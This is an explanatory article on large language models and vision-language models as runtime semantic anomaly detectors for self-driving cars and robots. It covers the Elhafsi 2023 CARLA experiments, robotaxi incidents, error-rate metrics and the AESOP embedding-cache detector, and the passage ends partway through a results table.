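# Vision-language and large language models as semantic anomaly detectors for robots and vehicles

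## What is a semantic anomaly, and why ask a language model about it?

A runtime monitor watches a robot while it operates and warns or intervenes when something is wrong. Since 2023, researchers have built such monitors from large language models (LLMs), which learn from vast amounts of text to read and write language, and vision-language models (VLMs), which take images or video together with text. The model receives the scene as a picture or a description in words and judges whether anything in it is abnormal or dangerous for the robot's task. It does not drive the car or move the robot arm. These monitors are mainly meant to detect semantic anomalies, which are scenes whose parts are familiar but whose combination or context can mislead the robot.

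Two Tesla owners filmed the standard examples of semantic anomalies in 2021. In April, Andy Weedman's Model 3 kept braking hard on a stretch of road with no stop sign. After a few drives, he noticed a billboard with a large picture of one. Futurism's *Tesla Keeps “Slamming on the Brakes” When It Sees Stop Sign* describes a second video, in which the car, with its Autopilot assistance system on, slows from 35 mph to a full stop in the middle of the road. In June, another owner was driving at about 80 mph behind a truck loaded with switched-off traffic lights, and filmed the dashboard display showing a continuous stream of traffic lights coming towards the car.

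Accounts of the second case differ on what the car did. According to Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?*, it never seemed to brake for the lights. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, list it as a disengagement, meaning Autopilot dropped out. They also rebuilt both scenes in the CARLA driving simulator with a simple car that obeys every sign and signal it detects. The simulated car stopped in places such as the middle of an intersection or a freeway.

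Elhafsi and colleagues call a situation a semantic anomaly when it is out-of-distribution (OOD) for the system as a whole but no individual thing in it is. OOD means unlike the data on which developers trained or tested a system. Nominal conditions are the ordinary ones in which the robot is known to work reliably. No single component failed on Weedman's road. The detector reported a stop sign, there was a stop sign of a kind, and the planner stopped for it, as it should. But the software had no check on whether this sign applied to this road. Common training sets do not supply one. The driving dataset BDD100K, for instance, does not mark which traffic lights are working and which a driver should disregard.

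Other failures can look like semantic anomalies to a passenger. A sensor fault corrupts the input, as when mud covers a lens, and comparing the camera with the laser scanner may expose it. A recognition error gives an object the wrong label. Levin, in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon*, describes cars that mistook a low yellow moon for a traffic light and a Burger King sign for a stop sign. An unfamiliar image contains objects or conditions missing from the training data, however they are arranged, such as the first snowfall for a car trained only in California.

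In practice, semantic anomalies can overlap with unfamiliar objects and recognition errors. Elhafsi and colleagues counted an elephant, a boat and an airplane in the next lane as semantic anomalies, though these are strange objects as much as strange combinations. Their simulated truck with traffic lights was a Tesla Cybertruck, which the car's object detector often missed, so that anomaly often involved a recognition error too.

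### What ordinary detectors measure

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors long predate large language models, and one common kind measures distance. An object-recognition network converts each image into a list of numbers, called features. The designer fits one or more Gaussian distributions to the features of many nominal images, then scores a new image by how far its features lie from them. For a single Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the usual score is the Mahalanobis distance, D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)), where x is the new image's feature vector. This distance is large when x differs from the mean in a direction in which nominal images hardly vary. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Because the score measures how unusual an image looks, a picture of a truck, a highway and traffic lights in an odd arrangement may still score low, since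 all three occur in nominal images.

A second kind of detector measures the network's own uncertainty. SCOD, the example that Elhafsi and colleagues tested, estimates how much a prediction could vary among versions of the network that fit the training data about equally well. If it could vary a lot, the training data did not determine the answer, and the prediction is suspect. This works when the network is uncertain, but a clear picture of a stop sign on a billboard looks so much like a real one that every version of the network will classify it as a stop sign. Even a detector with perfectly calibrated uncertainty could make this mistake with full confidence.

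The simulator trial supports this, though it included only 50 anomalies. With thresholds set so that 5 per cent of observations from nominal drives triggered an alarm, the distance measure detected 48 per cent of the anomalies and SCOD 30 per cent. SCOD detected 13 per cent of the billboard stop signs and 63 per cent of the trucks with traffic lights. The higher rate for trucks was probably because of the half-invisible Cybertruck. An early OpenAI language model questioned about the same scenes detected 92 per cent of the anomalies, but it also flagged 22 per cent of normal observations, compared with 7 per cent for SCOD, so it may have detected more anomalies partly because it raised alarms more readily.

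The ranking reversed when the researchers tried to catch the object detector's mistakes on ordinary drives. At false-alarm rates of roughly 50 per cent, SCOD found 80 per cent of the mistakes, the distance measure 39 per cent and the language model 9 per cent. A language model that reads a list of objects has little way of detecting errors in that list. Elhafsi and colleagues therefore recommend it as an addition to the older detectors.

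### Common sense without examples of failure

Developers usually deal with a case like Weedman's after it happens, by collecting images of it and retraining the system. This leaves the system unprepared for the first occurrence, and there is no obvious limit to the number of odd combinations. Retraining can also introduce new errors. A car that has learned to ignore signs on billboards may start to ignore real ones, a concern that Futurism's report on the billboard attributes to the car site Jalopnik. Training a detector on semantic anomalies in advance is also difficult because they are rare.

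People need no such training. A driver who has never seen a truck carrying traffic lights knows at once that they are cargo. Elhafsi and colleagues reasoned that an LLM, trained on an enormous record of human experience, might have enough of the same background knowledge to recognize that a traffic light on a truck isn't controlling traffic. Unlike many older detectors, such a monitor doesn't need the robot's training data or a record of its past failures. It can be adapted to a new task by changing its instructions. A VLM extends the idea by processing the image directly, so detection depends less on whether a list of objects includes the truck.

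General knowledge about roads does not include knowledge about a particular robot. The 2023 monitor had no access to the car's internal workings, and its only information about the car's strengths and weaknesses was what its designers hinted at in the prompt. A car built for cities fails in different places from one built for country roads, and a list of weaknesses written by hand goes out of date with the next software release. The model also has no record of the robot's past. If a car has passed the same billboard a thousand times without trouble, that is good evidence that the billboard is harmless to the car, but a model given only the current image cannot use that evidence. Some failures have no visible cause in the scene. The robot arm in the same research failed in about 30 per cent of its trials with nothing distracting on the table, sometimes reaching repeatedly for empty space.

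### Unusual and dangerous

A hazard is something that could cause harm in the current task, whether or not it is unusual. Some anomalies are hazards, but others are harmless.

| | Hazard in the current task | No hazard in the current task |
|---|---|---|
| **Semantic anomaly** | Dead traffic lights on a truck just ahead, for a car that brakes at red lights | The same truck parked in a yard well away from the route |
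| **Ordinary scene** | A school bus picking up children, its stop arm out | A cyclist riding on the sidewalk |

A monitor that flags whatever is odd will raise an alarm for cases in the top right cell but not for those in the bottom left, and many situations on the road belong in the bottom left. We need experiments to find out whether current models can keep the two questions apart.

### Incidents with robotaxis

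In June 2022 a driverless Cruise car ran over a hose that firefighters were using at an active fire, according to Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023). This is a semantic anomaly in the strict sense, because a hose is a familiar object when coiled on a fire engine but can pass for flat debris when it is full of water and lying across a lane. By 2026 the problem had spread. *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, reports a pattern of driverless cars entering active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. In the full letter of 8 July, NHTSA (2026) wrote that such scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" One of that year's incidents was closer to a failure of perception than to a semantic anomaly: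 in June a Zoox car drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026).

On 20 April 2026, an empty car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but then drove on, so perception was not the main problem. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which the company filed in May, gives only an interim remedy, which is to keep the cars away from faster roads when and where flooding is more likely.

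School buses have been the most persistent problem. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a Waymo car in Atlanta that stopped on 22 September 2025 for a bus letting children off, then steered around its front and drove past the extended stop arm. Waymo traced the general fault to a feature meant to keep its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The feature could classify a waiting car as blocking the bus and needing to move. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, dates the behaviour to a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predict what others on the road will do. The buses looked the same before and after the release, so a language model shown only the scene would have had no basis for rating it as riskier afterwards.

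Waymo cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the software fix. On 12 January 2026, in Austin, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles did the same, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary notice from the federal accident investigators. In November NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the reported incidents came after the month in which Waymo said it had updated every affected car, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

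Incident reports sometimes leave unclear whether a vehicle failed to recognise a hazard or recognised it and made the wrong decision. Waymo cars drove into closed freeway construction zones in April and May 2026, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to prioritising hazards wrongly, failing to recognise the zone, or both.

An alarm that only reported "flood water" would have given the car no new information in April, because the car had already detected the water. Partly for this reason, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, label each scene together with the car's action in it. For example, the car should drive past a picture of a stop sign without braking, but should brake for a live fire hose. They wrote 112 scenarios, each with a right and a wrong response, and based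 42 of them on documented incidents, including the fire hoses, the flood and the school buses. The test videos are computer-generated, so the results do not yet show how well such a monitor would work on real footage.

### Counting the errors

That work also provides the counts needed to calculate the error rates used to compare monitors. In the main test, a VLM judged 235 clips. The car behaved wrongly in 110 and properly in 125. The VLM flagged 85 of the wrong cases, missed the other 25, and raised 15 false alarms.

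| Measure | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (true positive rate, recall) | flagged anomalies ÷ all anomalies | 85 ÷ 110 = 77% |
| False-alarm rate (false positive rate) | flagged normal cases ÷ all normal cases | 15 ÷ 125 = 12% |
| Precision | correct alarms ÷ all alarms | 85 ÷ 100 = 85% |
| Balanced accuracy | average of the detection rate and the share of normal cases passed | (77% + 88%) ÷ 2 = 83% |

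Precision needs the most care because it depends on how common anomalies are in the test, and nearly half of these clips show one. If one clip in a thousand showed an anomaly on real roads, and the monitor kept the same detection and false-alarm rates, it would catch about 77 of the 100 anomalies in 100,000 clips. It would also raise nearly 12,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

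Detection rates also depend on how detections are counted. Elhafsi and colleagues checked the scene twice a second. They counted an anomaly as caught if the monitor flagged it at any moment while it was in view, but counted false alarms moment by moment. This rule makes some sense, since one timely warning may be enough, but it gives high detection rates to monitors that raise alarms too often. A monitor that raised an alarm at random on four checks in ten would catch over 99 per cent of the anomalies that stayed in view for five seconds.

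## How does a monitor describe a scene in words and question a language model?

In the driving monitor that Elhafsi and colleagues built in 2023, an object detector turns a camera frame into a list of phrases, and a program inserts the list into a prompt with fixed instructions. A language model then works through the list and classifies the scene as normal or anomalous. The model was text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released in November 2022 and withdrew in January 2024, so its scores are now only of historical interest. But later researchers have reused the design, and the experiment still shows where such a monitor goes wrong.

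### From a camera frame to a list of phrases

The monitor takes a frame every half second from the simulated car's single forward-facing camera. Elhafsi and colleagues passed each frame to OWL-ViT, an open-vocabulary object detector. The user gives this kind of detector its categories as text and can change them for each image, whereas an ordinary detector is limited to the categories its developers chose before training. The researchers wrote a vocabulary that ranged from types of vehicle to scenery, and paired the objects with short phrases such as "near the road", "on the bridge" or "on a billboard". The phrases that match a frame make up its scene description, which replaces the image in the prompt.

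Minderer, Gritsenko and colleagues (2022), in *Simple Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Vision Transformers*, explain how OWL-ViT finds these matches. They trained two networks, one for images and one for text, on 3.6 billion image-caption pairs. Each network produces an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its input. Training brings the embeddings of an image and its caption close together and keeps mismatched pairs apart. The researchers then adapted the image network to detection, using about two million images with labelled objects.

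The adapted network divides an image into at least 576 patches. For each patch i it proposes a box around a possible object and an embedding zᵢ of what the box contains. The text network turns each phrase j into an embedding qⱼ. Leaving out scaling constants, the probability that the phrase applies to the object is

p(i, j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−zᵢ · qⱼ)).

When the two embeddings point in similar directions, the product zᵢ · qⱼ is large and the probability is close to 1. A program keeps the phrases that score above a chosen threshold.

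The open-vocabulary detector can report only the phrases on its list. If the list lacks "truck carrying a traffic light", the detector may at best report "truck" and "traffic light", which would also fit an ordinary intersection. The detector scores each phrase as a whole, using a single embedding. For "image of a stop sign on a billboard", no separate step checks for a billboard, so a strong resemblance to a stop sign may be enough for the detector to report a billboard that is not there.

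Loukas, Bassir and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, show how much can depend on the vocabulary. They used OWL-ViT and a similar prompt on 12 real scenes that had caused driving systems to fail, and added phrases for these scenes to the vocabulary beforehand, such as "maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights". A car meeting such a truck for the first time would not have that phrase in its vocabulary. The language models also differed widely when given identical descriptions. For the truck, four open models from 2023 and 2024 gave the verdict "anomaly" with confidence between 18 and 85 per cent. The test included no normal scenes, so it did not measure a false-alarm rate.

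### Four questions about each object

The 2023 monitor's prompt first gives the language model the role of fault monitor for a self-driving car that relies on cameras. The model's job is to find anything that could make the car act unsafely, unpredictably or illegally. The prompt distinguishes normal observations, which do not harm the car's performance, from anomalies, which might. A worked example follows, with answers to four questions about each of the car's observations: a cyclist on the sidewalk, a car on the road and a pedestrian carrying a bright green balloon.

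| Question | Cyclist on the sidewalk | Car on the road | Pedestrian with a green balloon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this common to see while driving? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can it influence the vehicle's behaviour? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can the vehicle drive safely in its presence? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can it cause unpredictable or unsafe manoeuvres? | No | No | Yes |
| Classification | Normal | Normal | Anomaly |

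The reasoning about the balloon starts from the fact that pedestrians are common and may carry all sorts of things, including balloons. But the car might mistake a green balloon for a green traffic light and drive forward when it should be waiting at a red one, so it cannot drive safely near the balloon. The example therefore classifies the pedestrian as an anomaly, and this one anomaly makes the whole scene anomalous.

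All three objects are common, so the first question does not separate them. The car on the road and the balloon both influence the vehicle, but only the balloon is likely to trick it. The model therefore has to judge not only whether an object is strange, but also whether it could cause a mistake that a camera-driven car might make and a human driver would not.

After the example, the prompt ends with "I am driving on the road and I see:" and the list from OWL-ViT. Text-davinci-003 was built to continue the text it received, so it answered the same four questions for each new object and then gave an overall classification. Supplying worked examples is called few-shot prompting, and having the model write out intermediate reasoning before its answer is called chain-of-thought prompting. The overall classification is the monitor's output, and it did not affect the car's driving in the 2023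 test.

### Thirteen minutes of simulated driving

Elhafsi and colleagues prepared 69 drives across the public maps of the driving simulator CARLA. Twenty were ordinary drives past working stop signs or traffic lights. The other 49 included a stop sign on a billboard or poster, a truck carrying a traffic light, or a strange object in the next lane. They counted each period with an anomaly in view as one anomaly, which gave 50. The frames with no anomaly in view, called nominal observations, numbered 1,585, or about 13 minutes of driving at two frames a second.

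The right-hand column of the table comes from a second run, in which correct descriptions replaced those from OWL-ViT.

| Type of drive | Anomalies detected | False alarms | False alarms with correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, stop signs | none present | 9% of 309 | 3% |
| Ordinary, traffic lights | none present | 46% of 494 | 15% |
| Stop sign on a billboard | 15 of 16 | 14% of 248 | 4% |
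| Traffic light on a truck | 16 of 19 | 20% of 197 | 6% |
| Strange object | 15 of 15 | 7% of 337 | 0% |
| All drives | 46 of 50 (92%) | 22% of 1,585 | 8% |

The detection rate of 92 per cent is impressive for a model with no training on the task, but the false alarms would have made the monitor unusable. It raised about 350 of them in the 13 minutes, nearly two thirds of them on the ten ordinary drives with traffic lights. On those drives it averaged almost one false alarm a second, so a car that braked at every alarm would hardly have moved.

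The paper gives a false-alarm rate of 37 per cent for the 20 ordinary drives together, which is probably a misprint for 32. Adding 9 per cent of 309 frames to 46 per cent of 494 frames gives about 255 false alarms in 803 frames, or 32 per cent. The paper also reports that the monitor correctly passed 68 per cent of these frames, which fits 32 and not 37. The overall rate of 22 per cent also fits 32.

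### A fairer comparison with the older detectors

Of the two older detectors, SCOD caught only 30 per cent of the anomalies, but it also raised far fewer false alarms than the language model, so its lower detection rate is hard to interpret. The Mahalanobis distance allows a closer comparison because its overall false-alarm rate was 21 per cent, almost the same as the language model's 22. Elhafsi and colleagues had set its threshold to flag 5 per cent of frames on the ordinary drives, but the overall rate was higher because it also flagged 37 per cent of the anomaly-free frames on the drives with anomalies.

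At nearly equal false-alarm rates, the language model caught 46 of the 50 anomalies and the distance measure caught 24. The distance measure did best on the strange objects, catching 10 of 15. These objects looked rather like cartoons in the simulator, which helps a detector that responds to unusual appearance. The distance measure caught only 5 of the 16 stop signs on billboards.

The reverse test measured how well each monitor caught the object detector's own mistakes. A monitor that flags frames at random should flag about the same share of mistakes as of correct frames. SCOD did much better than that, catching 80 per cent of the mistakes while wrongly flagging 46 per cent of the correct frames. The distance measure did worse than random, with 39 per cent caught and 55 per cent false alarms, although the researchers credited it with some ability to find such errors. The language model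 did far worse than random, with 9 per cent caught and 42 per cent false alarms.

The language model's result arose because the mistakes were made by the car's object detector, while the monitor used its own detector, OWL-ViT. The language model received no output from the car's detector, so it could not have identified a disagreement between the two.

### When one alarm is enough

The comparison above still depends on the rule that one alarm at any moment while an anomaly is in view counts as a detection. Suppose a monitor raises alarms at random, with probability q at each check. The probability that it raises at least one alarm in n checks is

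1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

On the drives with anomalies, the language model flagged 12 per cent of the nominal frames. A monitor that flagged frames at random with probability q = 0.12 would detect 72 per cent of the anomalies that stayed in view for five seconds and 92 per cent of those that stayed for ten, the same as the language model's detection rate. Elhafsi and colleagues do not report how long the anomalies were in view, so readers cannot work out from the paper how many detections were due to chance.

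Luck probably does not explain most of the language model's detections. The distance measure benefited from the same rule and raised false alarms three times as often on these drives. Random alarms at its rate of 37 per cent would have detected 99 per cent of anomalies within five seconds, but the distance measure detected only 48 per cent. Either the anomalies were in view only briefly, or the measure's alarms came in long runs on some roads and rarely on others. Lucky detections by the language model would be less likely if the views were brief, or if its alarms also came in long runs.

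People who search sensor records for anomalies have argued for years about point adjustment, a closely related rule that credits a detector with a whole anomalous interval if the detector flags any moment in that interval. The original reasoning, according to *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), is that after one alert a human operator can examine the surrounding data and find the rest of the anomaly. But Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that random scores can match the best published detectors under point adjustment, as *Did We Actually Fix It?* (2026) recounts.

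*A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) separates counting by moment from counting by event. The CARLA test counts detections by event and false alarms by moment, so the two rates are not directly comparable. *Navigating the Metric Maze* describes two ways to make such a test stricter. It could require alarms during some minimum share of the interval, or count only those near its start. The second suits a vehicle better, because an alarm is of little use after the car has stopped in the middle of an intersection. The 2023 rule would count that alarm the same as one raised when the anomaly first came into view.

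### What correct descriptions changed

In the second run, Elhafsi and colleagues gave the language model correct descriptions in place of OWL-ViT's. The model detected all 50 anomalies, and the reported false-alarm rate fell from 22 to 8 per cent, though the figures for the separate types of drive suggest about 7. With ordinary traffic lights, the rate fell from 46 to 15 per cent. All four misses and roughly two thirds of the false alarms had therefore depended on faulty descriptions, and Elhafsi and colleagues concluded that the object detector was the main source of error.

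OWL-ViT often reported billboards that did not exist. In one frame, it labelled a real stop sign at the roadside as an image of a stop sign on a billboard. A language model that flags this description as anomalous is reasoning correctly from false information. The researchers suspected that OWL-ViT made these errors because the simulator's lighting made the background look flat.

The same group found more of these errors a year later. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, report that OWL-ViT most often described the simulator's stop signs as "an image of a stop sign" or "a picture of a stop sign". They attribute this to the difference between computer graphics and the photographs in its training data. The label was correct in a sense, since a rendered stop sign is a picture of one, but the monitor needed labels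 that distinguished stop signs in the simulated scene from pictures of stop signs.

Real photographs may reduce the problem, but Loukas and colleagues found that OWL-ViT still sometimes mislabelled or invented objects in real road scenes, possibly because of lighting, blur or camera noise. Minderer and colleagues tested their detector on rare categories that they had withheld from its detection training. Its best average precision, a measure of both finding objects and labelling them correctly, was 31 out of 100 on these categories.

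Other errors came from the language model's reasoning. It once raised an alarm over "a building by the road" because the building might block the car's view, although it classified the same phrase as normal in other scenes. In another frame, OWL-ViT correctly reported a stop sign on a billboard, but the language model classified it as normal because the car "should be able to recognize and obey stop signs." Obeying the sign was the mistake the monitor should have predicted. Rearranging the lists reversed both verdicts.

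The model could still make mistakes like this in the run with perfect descriptions without lowering its detection rate. A score of 100 per cent means the model raised at least one alarm for each anomaly, but it may have judged many of the individual frames normal.

Correct descriptions also made the task easier. Elhafsi and colleagues note that the verdict often depends on a small qualification. The model treats "traffic light" as commonplace and "truck carrying a traffic light" as an anomaly. Whoever writes the longer phrase has already noticed the relation that makes the scene unusual. The perfect score therefore shows that the language model could judge the danger once somebody had described the odd combination. This run did not test the ability to notice that combination in an image.

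Even a true description can mislead a language model. The model flagged "a house on the sidewalk" because it interpreted the phrase as a building blocking the way, when the house was beside the sidewalk. A more accurate detector would not have prevented this error, because the one used had already found a real house in roughly the right place.

### Giving the model the image

Elhafsi and colleagues suggested sending the image itself to a VLM, which needs no vocabulary written in advance and can check where the house is. Sinha and colleagues tried this in 2024 on the stop-sign and traffic-light scenes from CARLA. GPT-4V, working from images, had the same 89 per cent detection rate as a GPT-3 model working from OWL-ViT's lists, but its false alarm rate was 10 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the GPT-3 model. Part of the improvement may be due to GPT-4V being a newer model.

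Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, tested different inputs and prompts on the same model, an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, using real road images, half of them anomalous. In the simplest set-ups, the model received an image, an unstructured description of it, or both. In the others, the prompts told it to consider four layers of the scene in turn: the street, the infrastructure such as signs and signals, the movable objects, and the environment, including weather and light. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the precision and detection rates in the paper.

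| What Gemini 2.0 Flash received | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured description only | 40% | 10% |
| Image only | 62% | 16% |
| Image and unstructured description | 66% | 12% |
| Layered description only | 92% | 38% |
| Image with layered instructions | 94% | 38% |
| Image and layered description | 90% | 20% |

The detection rate was 62 per cent with the image alone and 40 per cent when an unstructured description replaced it. With layered descriptions, the difference almost disappeared. This suggests that much of the loss came from what the unstructured descriptions left out, and that a thorough description can preserve most of what the monitor needs.

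The layered prompts also led the model to raise more false alarms. With a layered description alone, it flagged 38 per cent of the normal scenes, nearly four times as many as with an unstructured description. Adding the image reduced this to 20 per cent and left the detection rate almost unchanged, presumably because the model could check the description against the image. The test may favour the layered method somewhat, because the same Gemini model drafted the labels before two people reviewed and corrected them.

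Newer models were not reliable with images alone either. Brusnicki and colleagues gave about 30 models an image and asked only whether the traffic scene was anomalous, yes or no. Of three models from 2025, GPT-5 detected 77 per cent of the anomalies, Gemini 2.5 Pro 70 per cent and Claude Opus 4.1 38 per cent. The images were small, at 360 lines, but larger images improved the results only slightly in a separate comparison, so low resolution was probably not the main cause of the misses.

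Sending the image directly also makes errors harder to trace. In the 2023 design, a researcher can read the list, find the invented billboard, correct the list and run the language model again. A VLM that answers yes or no from an image leaves no list to correct. If it describes the scene before answering, as in the layered method, the researcher has a partial record to check, but this takes more queries. Brusnicki and colleagues needed five per image.

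An image also does not show how a particular car will respond to the scene. Adejumo and colleagues found in 2026 that a VLM judging a driving video in a single step caught 54 per cent of the wrong actions and raised false alarms on 7 per cent of the proper ones. Their two-step monitor caught 77 per cent, with false alarms on 12 per cent. It first uses video that hides the outcome to predict what the car should do, and a fixed rule then compares this prediction with the car's actual path. The single-step monitor used only the video, so the gain may come from the path data as well as from the change of question.

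## Can a robot compare a scene with its own experience instead?

AESOP, a system that Sinha and colleagues built in 2024, gives a monitor a record of the robot's past, which a general-purpose language model lacks. Its fast detector stores embeddings of scenes in which the robot worked reliably and flags any new scene that doesn't closely resemble one of them. This detector measures only familiarity, so after an alarm, a slower language model judges whether the scene is dangerous.

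### Turning experience into a score

Before the robot sets out, its designers build a cache of embeddings from N nominal observations, taken from training data or earlier deployments. For each observation, they fill in a text template with the robot's job, its current task and the objects in view, and a language model turns the text into an embedding eᵢ. Sinha and colleagues found that the template needed this context because the embedding of an object label alone did not capture how the object related to the robot and its surroundings.

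While the robot operates, the same model embeds the current scene as e. The detector compares e with each cached embedding by cosine similarity,

cos(e, eᵢ) = (e · eᵢ) / (‖e‖ ‖eᵢ‖),

which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The simplest anomaly score is the highest similarity in the cache with its sign reversed:

s(e) = −maxᵢ cos(e, eᵢ).

A scene with a close match scores near −1, and a less familiar scene scores higher. In most of their experiments, Sinha and colleagues used the five closest embeddings rather than one, so the score depends less on a single odd entry.

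The detector also needs a threshold τ. To find it, the designers remove each cached embedding in turn and score it against the rest. Without this step every embedding would match itself perfectly and score −1. They set τ at the 95th percentile of these leave-one-out scores, which is the smallest value q that satisfies

(number of cached scenes with a leave-one-out score ≤ q) / N ≥ 0.95.

The detector raises an alarm when s(e) > τ.

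This example uses four cached scenes and invented embeddings of two numbers each. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands. The vectors here all have length 1, so their cosine similarity is the dot product e · eᵢ.

| Cached scene | Embedding | Closest other scene | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | (1, 0) | Car and bus | −0.96 |
| Car and bus | (0.96, 0.28) | Car ahead | −0.96 |
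| Bus at a stop | (0.80, 0.60) | Car and bus | −0.94 |
| Traffic light at a junction | (0.28, 0.96) | Bus at a stop | −0.80 |

At least 95 per cent of four scenes means all four, so τ is the highest score, −0.80. Suppose the car meets a bus at a traffic light, with the embedding (0.60, 0.80). The closest match is the bus at a stop, with a similarity of 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.96. The score is −0.96, which is below τ, so the scene passes. A truck carrying a traffic light, at (−0.60, 0.80), is closest to the traffic light at the junction, with a similarity of 0.60. Its score of −0.60 is above τ, so the detector raises an alarm.

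The ordinary traffic light has the highest score in the table because it is the only traffic light in the cache. If the designers had chosen the 75th percentile, τ would have been −0.94, and the detector would have flagged the traffic light when scoring it against the other three scenes.

### What the 5 per cent depends on

The threshold τ is set so that no more than 5 per cent of the cached scenes score above it when the detector leaves them out of the comparison. New nominal scenes should therefore cause false alarms about 5 per cent of the time, provided they come from the same mix of roads, weather and cameras as the cache. In a new town, ordinary scenes may be less similar to anything in the cache, and the false-alarm rate can be much higher. The threshold does not guarantee any particular detection rate, because no anomalies are used to calculate it.

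Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024), in *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors*, set out when an error rate of this kind is certain. The old and new nominal scenes must be exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have occurred is equally probable. The designers must also keep a separate set of n calibration scenes out of the cache. They can then calculate, for each new scene,

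p = (1 + number of calibration scenes that score at least as high) / (n + 1),

and raise an alarm when p is 0.05 or less. A nominal scene then causes a false alarm with a probability of at most 5 per cent. The value of p cannot fall below 1/(n + 1), so this rule can never raise an alarm with fewer than 19 calibration scenes.

The leave-one-out method saves data by using every scene both as a memory and for calibration, but the proof does not hold when scenes are reused this way. Hennhöfer and Preisach treat the method as an approximation that needs testing. In their tests on four small data sets with a nearest-neighbour detector, between 6 and 9 per cent of alarms were false, within their limit of 10 per cent. On one of the data sets, the method found 77 per cent of the anomalies, compared with 35 per cent when they set calibration data aside.

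Their data consisted of separate records, whereas a robot's camera produces long runs of nearly identical frames. If the designers leave out only one frame, the next one stays in the cache and matches it almost perfectly. The leave-one-out scores are then too low, the threshold becomes too strict, and ordinary frames from a new drive exceed it. Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, avoid this by leaving out the frame's entire drive.

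A cache can also go out of date when the robot's software changes. For example, after Waymo's August 2025 release, embeddings of earlier, successful encounters with stopped school buses would have made later encounters look familiar, so this kind of detector would probably have raised no alarm.

### Tests on written scenes

Sinha and colleagues first tested the detector on written lists of up to three objects, without cameras. They wrote 1,551 scenes for a warehouse robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt, 840 for a robotaxi and 18,400 for an air taxi that takes off and lands vertically. The anomalies included a leaking bottle of bleach on the belt, a traffic light on a truck and a landing site on fire. The air taxi was the hardest case because some of its anomalies differ only slightly from nominal scenes. For example, a flying bird counts as nominal, but a large swarming flock counts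 as an anomaly.

The detector classified 94 per cent of the air-taxi scenes correctly with embeddings from Mistral, a model with about 7 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers). It reached 93 per cent with embeddings from MPNet, which has 110 million parameters. OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 reached 75 per cent when it answered directly and 86 per cent with chain-of-thought.

MPNet also often did better than BERT-large, a model three times its size. MPNet's developers had trained it specifically to place sentences with similar meanings close together, and Sinha and colleagues concluded that this kind of training mattered more than size. Embeddings did not always beat GPT-4, however. OpenAI's Ada 002 reached only 85 per cent, and both MPNet and Mistral fell to 83 per cent with the threshold at the 75th percentile.

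The comparison with GPT-4 was also unequal. The cache covered almost every nominal concept in the test, while GPT-4 received a description of the robot's job but none of its recorded scenes. GPT-4 therefore had no information showing that the designers counted one bird as nominal and a flock as an anomaly. Sinha and colleagues argued that the records would not fit into the prompts of the time. Current models accept much longer prompts, so a fairer test would now be possible.

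The researchers tested what makes a cache useful by varying the number of scenes in it and, separately, the share of nominal concepts it covered. A concept could be an object or a combination, so "icy helipad" counted separately from "ice" and "helipad". Adding scenes improved accuracy quickly at first and then less and less, while accuracy rose steadily with the share of concepts covered. A cache that already has hundreds of recordings of dry helipads therefore gains more from its first recording of an icy one than from another dry one.

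A robot's stored experience can become more varied without more flying or driving. In one test, Sinha and colleagues flew a real drone in circles over ordinary clutter and embedded every combination of up to four of the objects it had detected. They also set the threshold differently, choosing a value that caught at least 90 per cent of the anomalies in a second recording, which contained unfamiliar and misplaced objects. This method controls the detection rate directly, but only for anomalies like those in the recording.

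### Familiar and unfamiliar routes

The next test used the simulated stop signs and traffic lights from CARLA. Besides the two text models, Sinha and colleagues tried CLIP, an OpenAI model that embeds the camera image itself. The two right-hand columns show the results after they removed from the cache all nominal frames from the routes where anomalies appeared.

| Monitor | Input | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Detection rate, routes removed | False-alarm rate, routes removed |
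|---|---|---|---|---|---|
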